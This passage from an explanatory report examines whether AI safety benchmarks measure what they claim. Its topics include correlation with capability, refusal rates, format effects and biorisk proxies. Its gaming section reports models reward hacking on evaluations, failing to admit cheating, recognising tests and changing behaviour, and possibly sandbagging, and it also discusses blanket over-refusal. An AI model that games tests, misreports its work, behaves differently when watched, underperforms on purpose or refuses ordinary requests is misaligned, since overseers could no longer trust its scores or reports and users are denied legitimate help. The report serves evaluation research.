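| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

TruthfulQA scores tracked general capability about as closely as scores on one mathematics exam track scores on another. The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability or to the computing power used in training.

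Tests of whether a model can identify the right answer tended to correlate strongly, while tests of how it behaves did not. A model can identify flattery as wrong and still agree with whatever the user says. But Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation, because plausible arguments about which tests are really about safety often turned out to be wrong.

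With only 26 models, the weaker correlations are very imprecise. A correlation of 33% would have a 95% interval from about −6% to 64% even if the models were independent, and several came from the same families. Discrim-Eval might therefore be more closely tied to capability than the table suggests. The corresponding interval for TruthfulQA is about 62% to 91%, so that result is much more certain.

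### Why a stronger model can look safer

Two ways of scoring calibration show how this happens. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is correct on 70% of the answers it calls 70% certain. One common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

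A model that is right half the time and always assigns 50% confidence to its answers is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90% of the time and always assigns 90% confidence. But the first gets a Brier score of 0.25 and the second gets 0.09, where lower is better, so the second looks better calibrated when it is only more accurate. The root-mean-square calibration error is zero for both models. Ren and colleagues found that on MMLU, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for the calibration error.

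The choice of questions can have the same effect. BBQ, a test of social bias, describes people in a situation and asks something like which of them was violent. Some questions are ambiguous because the text doesn't contain the answer, so the unbiased response is "unknown". When the text does contain the answer, a model mainly has to read carefully. The correlation with capability was −37.3% for the ambiguous questions and 76.8% for the unambiguous ones. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported results on the unambiguous questions as a safety measure, although BBQ's creators had included them only for comparison.

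A developer that trained a bigger model and did nothing else could therefore publish better "safety" scores on TruthfulQA, ETHICS and half of BBQ.

More capable models may be safer in some ways. A model that knows the correct dose of a drug is less dangerous to a patient than one that guesses, and this is still a safety improvement if the model is also better at algebra. Ren and colleagues largely accept this point. If a test captures a desirable safety property that improves with capability, they expect later models to get better at it anyway and advise safety researchers to work on something else.

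A high correlation weakens the claim "we have made progress on safety" more than the claim "this model makes fewer dangerous mistakes", which may still be true. But readers can infer little about total risk from either claim. In the same data, the models that did best on TruthfulQA also tended to have the most knowledge about biological weapons, so a developer that reported only the TruthfulQA result would give a very misleading picture.

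A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good either, because a test that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero.

The correlations were also measured on 2024 models and may have changed since. Among those models, the more capable ones were somewhat easier to jailbreak, but years of work on safeguards could have reversed this. A safety test can even become a capability test while its questions stay the same. Ren and colleagues think this had already happened to ANLI, a set of questions written to fool the best language models of its day. ANLI may once have measured robustness to trickery, but among the 2024 models its correlation with capability was 81.5%.

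### Eight benchmarks, three abilities

More recent work asks whether safety benchmarks measure the same thing as each other. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models to 5,255 questions in eight benchmarks. They analyzed the answers with a method that educational testers use for exams, which estimates the properties of each question as well as the ability of each test-taker. The probability that a model gives the answer the benchmark rewards is

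P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates able models from less able ones. Take a question of difficulty 0 and two models with abilities of 1 and −1. If the discrimination is 2, the better model passes 88% of the time and the worse one 12%. If it is 0.2, they pass 55% and 45% of the time, and the question is nearly useless for telling them apart.

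About ten questions, chosen one at a time to suit each model, were enough to estimate the model's full score on several of the benchmarks. A benchmark with hundreds of harmful requests may therefore measure much less than its length suggests.

Using the 134 models with complete data, the researchers then looked for a smaller number of underlying abilities that could explain the results on all eight benchmarks. A single "safety" ability explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data badly. Three abilities explained 77%. One ability was clearly too few, but the exact number is debatable because one of their checks supported two instead of three.

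One of the three is called "refusal strictness". HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests, both measure it, and their results correlate at 0.89. Truthfulness has a correlation of only 0.01 with refusal strictness, so a model's TruthfulQA score is practically useless for predicting whether it will refuse to help with a crime.

The benchmarks' labels did not always match how their results grouped. Like HarmBench, Do-Not-Answer is a collection of harmful requests, but its results were grouped with TruthfulQA's. A developer that replaced HarmBench with Do-Not-Answer could say it was still testing refusals, but it would be ranking models on something quite different.

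The third ability, "contextual harm", is based on AdvBench (another set of harmful requests) and Health-ORSC (a medical one). These are the only two of the eight benchmarks graded by searching the answers for particular strings of text, so the third ability may partly reflect the grading method rather than how models handle contextual harm.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

Models that refused more dangerous requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse dangerous requests, have correlations of between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that sound harmful. A high score on a refusal test may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to answer.

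Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) acknowledges that "safer than its predecessor" means a model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. It says a safety test should measure whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be, neither of which a refusal rate measures.

Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* recounts Anthropic's main example, conversations about suicide and self-harm. A model that refused every question about them could get an excellent refusal score, but it would turn away someone in crisis without offering support or pointing them to human help, which Anthropic counts as a failure. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding the operational details that would enable harm, and says the appropriate response is "rarely a flat refusal".

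Refusal rates are popular partly because they are easy to collect. Almost anyone can tell whether a model declined to answer, but a grader can only judge whether an answer about a pathogen left out the dangerous part if they know which part is dangerous. Anthropic therefore recommends that subject specialists and measurement specialists design the tests together.

Anthropic also recommends measuring refusals of harmless requests, which catches the crudest failure, a model that scores well by refusing too much. Alder's model refuses 94% of harmful requests and 6% of harmless ones. Suppose a second model refuses 98% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones. It scores higher on harmful requests alone, but it is useless for a large share of ordinary questions. If Alder averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless ones, the first model scores 94% and the second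 79%. Alder may give harmful requests more weight, but the first model scores higher until that weight reaches about 89%.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a public index of this kind in December. The company, which compares AI models commercially, combines five tests and gives refusals of harmful requests more weight than answers to harmless ones. The index starts with harms that have no legitimate use and that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment. This choice is sensible because refusal is a much better proxy for safety when there is no good reason to ask. But it also means a manipulative model could top the index.

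Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and tests downloadable models without separate safety filters. The results fairly show what a determined attacker could get from each, since the attacker can leave the filters off a downloaded model, but they don't compare how well the developers trained the models to refuse.

### The same questions in a different format

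A test of a model's character shouldn't depend much on how the questions are laid out. *Safety Under Scaffolding* checked this on six leading models with four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether models refuse too often or too rarely. The models answered both directly and through three kinds of surrounding software, called scaffolds. One scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, another had a second copy of the model criticize the first copy's answer, and the third, map-reduce, split each question into pieces. The study registered its main hypotheses in advance and analyzed 60,112 scored answers.

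The first two scaffolds made almost no difference on average. Map-reduce lowered the combined safety score by 7.3 percentage points, but part of the drop came from the question format. When the software split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, so the copies of the model working on the pieces were answering a different question.

A smaller experiment, with five models and 4,400 responses, therefore compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions.

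| Questions | Effect of removing the answer options |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 19.6 points higher |
| BBQ (social bias) | 4.8 points higher |
| Facts about AI (not a safety test) | 1.0 point lower, not statistically significant |
| MMLU (general knowledge, not a safety test) | 9.2 points lower |

Some of these gaps may come from the grading. A program read off the multiple-choice answers, while another language model judged the open-ended ones. The study can't separate the format's contribution to the 19.6 points from the grader's, but a reader of a system card would face the same problem. The least sycophantic model also changed, from GPT-5.2 in the multiple-choice version to Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-ended one, so either developer could have truthfully claimed first place by choosing the format that favored it.

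Some differences were even larger than the averages showed. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Anyone who wants to know how a model will behave in a particular product has to test it in something close to that product.

The study also tested whether a single combined score could reliably separate safer models from less safe ones. The score's reliability was 0.251 on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so it could be anywhere from useless to very good. This is a good argument against basing release decisions on one number, especially since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that safety results don't reduce to one ability. It doesn't prove that combined scores never work, and Artificial Analysis uses different tests on many more models.

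The study had its own problem with construct validity. The questions it originally registered as a sycophancy test came from a published collection, but a closer look showed that they tested knowledge of facts about AI, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism, instead of flattery. The researcher replaced them and kept the old ones as a comparison. A single researcher also built much of the testing software with Opus 4.6, one of the models in the study. The map-reduce result held up without Opus, but another team should repeat the work.

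### Biology questions and laboratory work

The most direct way to check a proxy is to compare it with the outcome it stands for. Developers can rarely do this for catastrophic risks, but researchers have tried it for one part of the problem in biology.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. According to Epoch AI, results from these tests are the easiest to compare between companies and over time, and outsiders can usually look at sample questions to see what a score means. But a question about a laboratory procedure can leave out the hard part, which is often getting the procedure to work.

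In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial that tested the harder question of whether language models help novices carry out real laboratory procedures. They assigned 153 novices to use either language models or the internet without them. About four people (5.2%) in the language model group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the other group.

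By February 2025, the top language model was already well ahead of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The novices with models still did not do much better than those without on the main measure, although someone who took that test result as a measure of danger would have expected them to.

However, the trial is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because almost everyone failed. The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 10 percentage points worse with a model to 7 points better, so a model that nearly doubled the completion rate could have produced the same result. The outcome is hard to use for the same reason that a test on which every model scores zero can't rank models. The group with models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences were not statistically significant.

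The participants used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. xAI's Grok 4.6 scored nearly twice as high on the virology test as the best model of early 2025. The trial gives a reason to doubt that such an increase makes novices twice as effective, but it can't show that the increase makes no difference. It also provides little evidence about people with training. The molecular biologists in Anthropic's trial did better with Opus 4.6, but they only had to write plans, not carry them out.

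A proxy can also misestimate how often something happens and still rank models correctly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares how models responded to warnings in tests and in real use. The models that reasoned most about what a test was measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test overstated how badly they behaved. But models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so it was of some use for choosing between two models, even though its failure rate would have been a poor forecast of the rate in real use.

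OpenAI had records of real use to compare with its tests, but no such records exist for a risk that hasn't happened yet. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is very hard to make sure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. xAI's use of MASK as a proxy for loss of control had this weakness.

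### What makes one proxy easier than another

Multiple choice is the best-known shortcut. With four options, a model that knows nothing gets 25% by guessing, and one that knows a little can do better by ruling out the least plausible answers. A would-be attacker doesn't get a list of procedures that includes the correct one, so the format makes the model look more capable than it is. That errs on the side of caution when the test is meant to rule out a dangerous capability.

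For safety properties, though, multiple choice can be the harder format, as the sycophancy and bias results show. This is probably because an open-ended answer lets the model hedge. When a user states a strong political opinion and asks whether the model agrees, the model can describe both sides in an open-ended answer, but it has to pick one if the only options are "agree" and "disagree". So switching from multiple choice to open questions doesn't necessarily make a test stricter, and the developer has to run both versions to find out.

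Single-message tests are easier to pass than tests that use long conversations. Anthropic points out that people get harmful information out of models by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Even without escalation, a model with a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer to each message would give at least one in nearly 10% of five-message conversations, if the chances were independent. A skilled attacker would presumably succeed more often by learning from each reply.

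Public questions become easier once they appear in models' training data, and a fixed set of attacks can become easier even if it doesn't. Ren and colleagues found that scores correlated strongly with capability on older tests written to fool earlier models, such as ANLI, but negatively on attacks that a program generated by searching for weaknesses. The contrast was even clearer for image classifiers. The correlation was 97.9% on a fixed set of confusing photographs and −41.8% on images that a program had altered to fool the model being tested. General improvement was enough to do well on the first kind of test but not the second. However, a fixed list of human-written jailbreaks also had a negative correlation, so a test isn't necessarily easy because it is fixed.

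Finally, a lenient grader can make any test easy. If a model says "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" and then explains how to do it, a program that searches for apologies would record a refusal. The same program would record a failure if a model gave a careful, harmless answer without apologizing. *Safety Under Scaffolding* used a language model as its main judge of refusals, and found that a keyword search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of its five exploratory findings.

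Language models make mistakes as graders too. Anthropic recommends checking their grades against those of human experts, which takes time but needs only a sample of answers. If experts reread 200 of the answers that Alder's grader had passed and found 20 harmful ones, Alder could estimate that about a tenth of all the passes were wrong and that its score should be about 85% instead of 94%.

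## What evidence is there of gaming, by developers or by models?

A developer or a model games a test by raising the score without improving the property the test was meant to measure. This differs from a test being too easy because of a lenient grader, which can happen without anyone intending it. According to Goodhart's law, when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A score is informative only while it moves with the property, and anyone who works directly on the score can change it without changing the property.

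"Gaming" covers several practices, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. In the table, "documented" means somebody observed the practice directly, and "inferred" means the facts fit both the practice and an innocent explanation. "Not found" means the cases and studies covered here contain no evidence of the practice, which doesn't prove it never happens.

| Practice | Grade | Basis |
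|---|---|---|
| Developers train toward a known test | Inferred | Such training works, and developers have the data for it |
| Developers publish only favorable results | Documented on a general leaderboard, inferred for safety tests | Private trials of many versions, and tests that vanish after bad results |
| Developers swap a safety test to get a pass | Not found | Several suspicious changes, but no evidence of the motive |
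| Models exploit flaws in a test | Documented | Three outside organizations measured it, with very different rates |
| Models recognize a test | Documented | Two developers report it, but nobody knows how often it happens |

### Training toward a known test

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a developer can gain by training on data from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They kept the total amount of training fixed and raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data brought only limited benefits on other tasks, so most of the gain was specific to the leaderboard.

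Some developers had far more of this data than others. A company that runs its own model for the Arena receives every request users send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. The study shows that these companies could have trained on the data and would have gained from it, but not that they trained on it.

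Most of the evidence on safety tests is of overlap between test and training data, as in OpenAI's prompt-injection tests. This overlap can be accidental, but it can inflate a safety score as much as deliberate gaming would.

A developer could check whether its model has learned to react to the wording of a public refusal test by rewording the requests. Suppose the model refuses 94% of the original requests but only 70% after an expert rewrites each one to ask for the same harmful thing in different words. The model has probably learned to react to the original wording, although the rewritten requests might also just sound less alarming. To distinguish these explanations, the developer could ask people to rate how harmful each version seems and compare only the pairs they rate equally. Even a large gap would not show that anyone at the company intended it.

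### Publishing the best of many scores

Singh and colleagues' main finding is that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten. The researchers found no academic laboratory doing this, and they suspect that only some participants knew it was possible.

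Publishing only the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are equally good, because every score is partly luck and the highest probably benefited from more luck than the others. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other companies' models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. On the Arena's scale, a 38-point lead means winning only about 55% of head-to-head votes, but scores at the top of the table were close enough for small differences to matter.

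The 95% intervals around the identical copies' scores were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. If a company entered 27 identical copies and published only the best result, luck alone would inflate the score by about two standard errors, or 20 points, on average. The paper also reports a simulation of the gain from choosing among versions that differ. Its two figures, about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 points from 20, are hard to reconcile, so the experiment with real models is a better guide.

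Meta's private testing is documented, but the researchers had to infer how much it helped, because they could not see the private versions' scores. Many of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard and began investigating it after one of its own models appeared in fewer contests than expected. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Their data end in April 2025, so they may not reflect how the Arena works now.

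A developer has to choose which version to release, and choosing the one people prefer is sensible and not dishonest in itself. The published score would be fair if the company then tested the chosen version again and reported the second result, whatever it was. Singh and colleagues instead recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score and limit each company to a fixed number of private versions at a time, such as three.

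Developers can also select scores in a way that errs on the side of caution. In its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6, Anthropic counted the highest score from any version of the model, so any luck in that score made the model look more dangerous than it was.

### Choosing among five safety tests

A developer that runs several safety tests and publishes only some of the results can exploit luck in the same way as on Chatbot Arena, which isn't itself a safety test. Suppose a developer called Alder runs five independent tests on a dangerous model, and the model has a probability of 0.3 of passing each. It fails all five with probability 0.7^5, or about 0.17, so it passes at least one with probability of about 0.83, and Alder can usually publish a pass.

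How much a pass should reassure a reader also depends on how often safe models pass. Suppose a safe model passes each test with probability 0.9, and the reader initially thinks Alder's model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous.

| What the reader learns | Probability if safe | Probability if dangerous | Reader's confidence that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| It passed one test that Alder had named in advance | 0.90 | 0.30 | 75% |
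| It passed at least one of the five | Over 0.999 | 0.83 | 55% |
| It passed all five | 0.59 | 0.002 | Over 99% |

If Alder publishes a single pass and doesn't mention the other four tests, the reader will think the first row applies when the second does. The reader's confidence will then rise from 50% to 75%, when it should rise only to 55%.

Real tests are rarely independent. If the five tests always agreed with each other, a dangerous model would pass at least one with probability 0.3, the same as if there were only one test, so Alder would gain nothing by choosing among them. But passing all five would also be no stronger evidence of safety than passing one, and the reader's confidence in the last row would fall from over 99% to 75%. If the tests all agreed half the time and were independent the other half, a dangerous model would pass at least one with probability 0.57.

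Scores on some safety tests are negatively correlated, which gives a developer who chooses which results to report a better chance of finding a pass than if the tests were independent. A model that does badly at refusing harmful requests will often do well at answering harmless ones. If the results of five tests were negatively correlated enough, a dangerous model could be certain to pass at least one, even with only a 0.3 chance of passing each. A developer would gain much less from choosing between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, because they rank models in nearly the same order.

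Outsiders rarely know which tests a company ran, so it is hard for them to tell how often developers select safety results like this. xAI's later Grok cards omit the two agent tests on which Grok 4.20 had done badly, which fits the pattern, but xAI may have had other reasons. This is why the grade for safety tests is only "inferred".

A developer may also have a say in what outsiders publish. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of it. However, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

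### No proven case of swapping a test to pass

None of the cases in the earlier sections shows a developer replacing a safety test to get a pass. xAI's changes to MASK come closest, but xAI kept the limit for months after two models had exceeded it. Nobody outside the company knows whether its newer models would have failed under the old rules. OpenAI's move to Production Benchmarks lowered its published scores, while a developer looking for a pass would want to raise them.

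Stronger evidence would have to show that a developer ran the old test, saw a failing result and chose the new test because the model would pass it. Dated internal records or a former employee's testimony could show this. Published system cards almost never could, because a developer can publish the same scores whether it replaced the test for good reasons or to hide a failure.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

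There is much more direct evidence about models, because testers can read records of what a model did during a test. Developers train models by rewarding success on tasks, and a model can settle on an unintended solution that earns a high reward, according to NIST, the US standards agency. This is called reward hacking, and the same habits can appear in tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that models from several developers were getting impossibly high scores by exploiting METR's tasks. The models seemed to understand what people wanted, since they disavowed cheating when asked about it.

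A year later, cheating prevented METR from getting a usable measurement. METR summarizes a model's ability as a 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software, and the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

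| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure may be too harsh, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it without cheating. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

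Scoring cheating as failure gives the lowest estimate of what the model can do, so it is the less cautious choice for a rule-out test. It is still a reasonable standard method for comparing models, since a user who wants working software gains nothing from a faked result. But a safety claim that quoted only the 11.3-hour figure would hide how much that figure depends on the scoring rule.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not capable of fully automating AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it no longer rests on METR's own measurement, even though no one had replaced the test.

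### How often models cheat

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published cheating rates for five models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs for each. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of its runs, or 14.1%. The rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The gap between the highest and lowest rates probably isn't due to chance, though the gaps between the three OpenAI models could easily be. AISI treats all the rates as lower bounds, because the language model used to detect cheating may have missed some cases.

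More capable models did not cheat more often. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI thinks the rate depends substantially on how developers train their models. If so, developers can reduce cheating without waiting for more capable models. But testers can't rely on models to report cheating. When AISI asked, the models described their behavior as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

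The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, found much higher rates with its CheatBench, which puts a tempting shortcut into each task. In September, Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported cheating rates from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. The instructions don't explicitly forbid the shortcut, so some of the behavior CheatBench counts might not be cheating under a stricter definition. By October, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the next best model.

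An average like this depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain game tasks but in 100% of the knowledge-work scenarios, such as writing reports. Its overall cheating rate would be 52.5% on a test with equal numbers of both, but 14.5% if nine in ten tasks were games, and it could then be described as one of the more honest models. Instructions can also affect the rate. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that telling a model to do its own work sometimes helps, and METR thinks the wording of its tasks may have affected the rates it observed.

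The widest range comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in late 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the model cheated. The first, second, fifth and sixth rates in the table below come from Gray Swan's page, and the others come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

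| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra in the same scenarios. A difference that large is unlikely to come from scoring details, and it supports AISI's view that how a developer trains a model matters. But these rates can't be compared with those from CheatBench or AISI, which used different tasks and definitions. Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs on one test and 11% on another, and neither figure is its overall cheating rate.

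The low cheating rates for OpenAI's newest models could mean that OpenAI has largely fixed the problem METR found in June, or that the models have learned to avoid detection. METR had warned of the second possibility, saying that it might become more worried if later models showed much less bad behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly overt, which gave METR some comfort because it thought OpenAI would probably also notice something worse. The 0.8% rate is reassuring only if Gray Swan's graders catch most of the cheating, not just the obvious cases. Outsiders can't tell from the rate alone whether the models cheat less or hide it better. METR says that finding out would take deep access to a developer's internal systems.

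### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is separate from cheating, because a model can exploit a flaw without considering whether the task is a test, and can recognize a test and still do the work honestly. In the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models became highly focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation and tried to obtain its solutions. Kumari notes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that OpenAI did not explicitly conclude that the models knew they were being tested.

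In one OpenAI training run, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. This suggests that training can produce such awareness quickly, though one run can't show how common such a rise is. Researchers can also count only the awareness they detect, so part of a rise could come from a model mentioning tests more often rather than recognizing them more often.

Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report describes the same difficulty. Anthropic found that in some scenarios its models recognized an evaluation and changed their behavior, and according to Kumari, the company thinks they may do so more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic is also concerned about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. A model might sandbag because a person told it to, or to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring. Unlike cheating, sandbagging makes a model look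 less capable than it is, which is falsely reassuring in a test for dangerous capabilities.

How much test awareness distorts a result depends on how the model behaves when it recognizes a test. Suppose Alder's model lies in 10% of conversations when it doesn't recognize a test and never lies when it does. If it recognizes 2% of tests, Alder measures a lying rate of 9.8%. If it recognizes 20.6%, Alder measures 7.9%, which is too low but not badly misleading. If it recognizes 95%, Alder measures 0.5%, and the test is nearly worthless. The distortion could be serious even at 20.6% if the recognized tests included most of those in which the model would otherwise have lied.

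Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better, though. In OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use, the models that reasoned most about the test behaved worse in it than they did with real users. A high rate of test awareness is therefore a reason to trust a behavioral test less, but we can't infer from it whether the score is too high or too low.

### Why a new test can restore the evidence

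Most gaming is specific to one test. Learning the wording of one set of requests doesn't help a model with requests it has never seen, and a flaw in one test's software usually doesn't exist in another's. If a developer chose the highest of 27 scores, the part of that score due to luck won't carry over to the next test.

The reader who learned that Alder's model had passed at least one of five tests was only 55% confident that it was safe. Suppose Alder now commits to a sixth test, independent of the others, and promises to publish the result whatever it is. However carefully Alder picked the earlier result, a dangerous model still has only a 0.3 probability of passing the new test, while a safe one has a 0.9 probability. If the model passes, the reader's confidence should rise to about 78%. If Alder instead ran several new tests and published only a pass, it would have weakened the new evidence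 in the same way as the old.

The new test also has to be different enough from the earlier one. If the dangerous model passed the earlier test because of a weakness that both tests share, such as a grader that counts any apology as a refusal, the model will pass again and the reader will learn almost nothing.

Gray Swan tries to preserve its tests by keeping the questions private, and it says it publishes every result, which makes it much harder for developers to choose which results the public sees. But testers usually reach a proprietary model through its developer's servers, so the developer may receive the questions when the test runs, just as companies received the Arena's requests. Unless the developer has agreed not to keep the questions, they could stop being private after the test's first use.

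A new test reduces the problem of evaluation awareness only if models find it harder to recognize as a test. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. It doesn't expect this to be enough, because its measures of awareness are imperfect and it might not notice if models began to recognize the new scenarios too. So it also monitors models after deployment, where the evidence doesn't depend on a model mistaking a test for real use.

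## How can results from an old and a new test be compared?

A new test has no earlier scores to compare with. Suppose Alder's latest model gives harmful answers to 29% of the requests in a new test, and an earlier model gave them to 50% of the requests in the old one. The latest model may be safer, or the new requests may be easier to handle. People who write school exams have worked on this problem for decades. Their solution, called linking, is to find a rule that puts scores from different tests on one scale.

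The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), a chapter on American school tests, compares linking the scores of two tests with converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The temperature formula is exact because both scales measure the same thing. Two exams rarely do, and even when they do, the formula for converting their scores is only an estimate.

### Equating and the weaker kinds of link

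The value of a link between two tests depends mostly on how similar the tests are. Linn's *Linking Results of Distinct Assessments* (1993) distinguishes five kinds of link. The National Research Council counts four, because it treats two of Linn's kinds as versions of moderation.

| Kind of link | What it requires | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | Two versions of one test, with the same specification, difficulty, reliability and purpose | Using either score in place of the other |
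| Calibration | Tests of the same subject that differ in length, difficulty or reliability | A common scale, with different margins of error |
| Projection | The same people taking both tests, which may measure different things | Predicting one score from the other, in one direction only |
| Moderation | Very little, since both the tests and the test-takers may differ | Very general comparisons |

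Equating has such strict conditions because it should make no difference to a test-taker which version she gets, and equal difficulty alone doesn't ensure that. Suppose Alder may release a model only if its harmful-answer rate is below 50%, and the model's true rate is 55%. The model would pass a test of 500 requests by luck about 1% of the time, but it would pass an equally difficult test of 40 requests about 21% of the time, because the shorter test is less reliable. Examiners have similar lore that a student who expects to fail should pick the less reliable exam.

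Moderation is a loose way to link results, and it can rely on judgment alone. If experts at two companies each decide that a model would give a novice "meaningful help" with a weapon, they have linked their results in this way, even if their tests had nothing in common.

Examiners can link two tests by giving both to the same people, giving each to a randomly chosen half of a group, or giving two groups different tests plus a short third test that everyone takes. The first method has drawbacks in schools because students get tired and may pick up hints from the first test. Language models don't get tired, and a model that starts each conversation afresh can't carry hints from the first test into the second. A developer can therefore run some models, called anchor models, on both tests.

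An AI developer has far fewer test-takers, though, and may have only three models. When American researchers linked eight reading tests in the early 1970s, they tested 200,000 students to establish national norms and 21 groups of about 5,000 students to connect the tests.

### A worked conversion

Suppose Alder has three anchor models, A, B and C, with these harmful-answer rates. Lower is better.

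| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% |
| B | 50% | 26% |
| C | 60% | 32% |

Linear equating adjusts one set of scores to have the same average and spread as the other. The old scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the new ones average 26 with a standard deviation of 6. Each point on the old test is therefore worth 6/10, or 0.6, of a point on the new one, and since 0.6 × 50 is 30, Alder has to subtract 4 to get to 26:

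new = 0.6 × old − 4

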